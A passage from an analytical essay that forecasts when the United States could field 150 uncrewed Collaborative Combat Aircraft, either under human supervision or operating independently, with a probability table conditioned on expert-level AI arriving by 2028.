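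Cheaper weapons might also change a war before CCAs do. The drones in *AI 2027* are the size of insects and birds, and would be much easier than jets to make by the million. But like the small drones in Ukraine, they couldn't do a CCA's job.

### Whether CCA is too fast a guide

CCA may be reaching its milestones quickly because they are easy compared with fighting autonomously. Humans choose the targets and approve the shots, the test missiles targeted simulated aircraft, and a pilot in a crewed fighter makes the hardest judgments.

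Before the crewed fighter could be removed, the jets would have to find and identify enemies with no pilot nearby, and keep working as a group after losing contact with everyone else. The CCA schedule doesn't include these abilities, and they have no dates of their own. Adding a year or two to that schedule therefore isn't a sound way to forecast when the jets could operate without a crewed fighter.

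The 68 months are also only a plan, and CCA could slip as the Navy's MQ-25 did. If CCA took 90 months to reach 150 working jets, it would get there in October 2031. A similar program with AI speeding up 40 percent of the work tenfold would then take 58 months instead of 44.

The objections apply to different forecasts. For a supervised force, the design exists and the factories are running, so the main uncertainty is ordinary delay, which a war or AI-run factories could shorten. For an independent force, the CCA dates are mostly a lower limit, because they help estimate when there could be enough jets but are little help in estimating when the jets could fight alone.

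### Two estimates

The estimates below are for the United States. A supervised force means at least 150 CCAs in operational units, with mission autonomy that can carry out combat tasks while humans choose the targets and approve the shots. An independent force means at least 150 uncrewed jets that have shown in repeated, demanding exercises that they can find, identify and attack targets with no crewed fighter in the air. Humans on the ground could still authorize its attacks.

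Both depend on whether AI that beats top experts at nearly all tasks arrives soon. A reasonable starting point is a 40 percent chance that it arrives by the end of 2028. This is toward the lower end of the range that Lifland and colleagues give for a year earlier, the end of 2027. It is lower than their numbers suggest because AI progress was behind the pace of *AI 2027* when they graded it, and because companies or governments may slow down.

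| By the end of | Supervised force, if such AI arrives by 2028 | Supervised force, if not | Supervised force, overall | Independent force, if such AI arrives by 2028 | Independent force, if not | Independent force, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 15% | 19% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| 2032 | 80% | 65% | 71% | 45% | 10% | 24% |
| 2035 | 92% | 85% | 88% | 75% | 35% | 51% |
| 2040 | 95% | 92% | 93% | 90% | 65% | 75% |

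Each overall figure is a weighted average of the two cases, with weights of 40 and 60 percent. For 2032, for example, the chance of an independent force is 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 10, or 24 percent. The inputs are judgments, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

The chance that the supervised force exists reaches 50 percent during 2031, more than a year after the Air Force's goal. The later date allows for late budgets, slow production growth and mission autonomy that takes longer than planned. Better AI changes this estimate only modestly because building the jets is the slowest remaining work. The chance never reaches 100 percent because the Air Force could cancel the program or switch to a different aircraft before it had 150.

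Better AI makes a much larger difference to the independent force, because by the early 2030s there should be hundreds of jets that could operate independently once the software is good enough. If expert-level AI arrives by 2028, the force has an even chance of existing by about 2033. If it doesn't, the odds reach that level in the late 2030s. In either case, the biggest uncertainty is whether the Air Force wants such a force, since it currently has no plan for one. A war in which jamming kept cutting CCAs off from their pilots could lead it to want one within months.

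The estimated date for the first supervised force in any country should be perhaps a year earlier. China can build aircraft in large numbers and might reach 150 uncrewed combat jets before the United States does, though outsiders would struggle to tell how many of them were flown by software.
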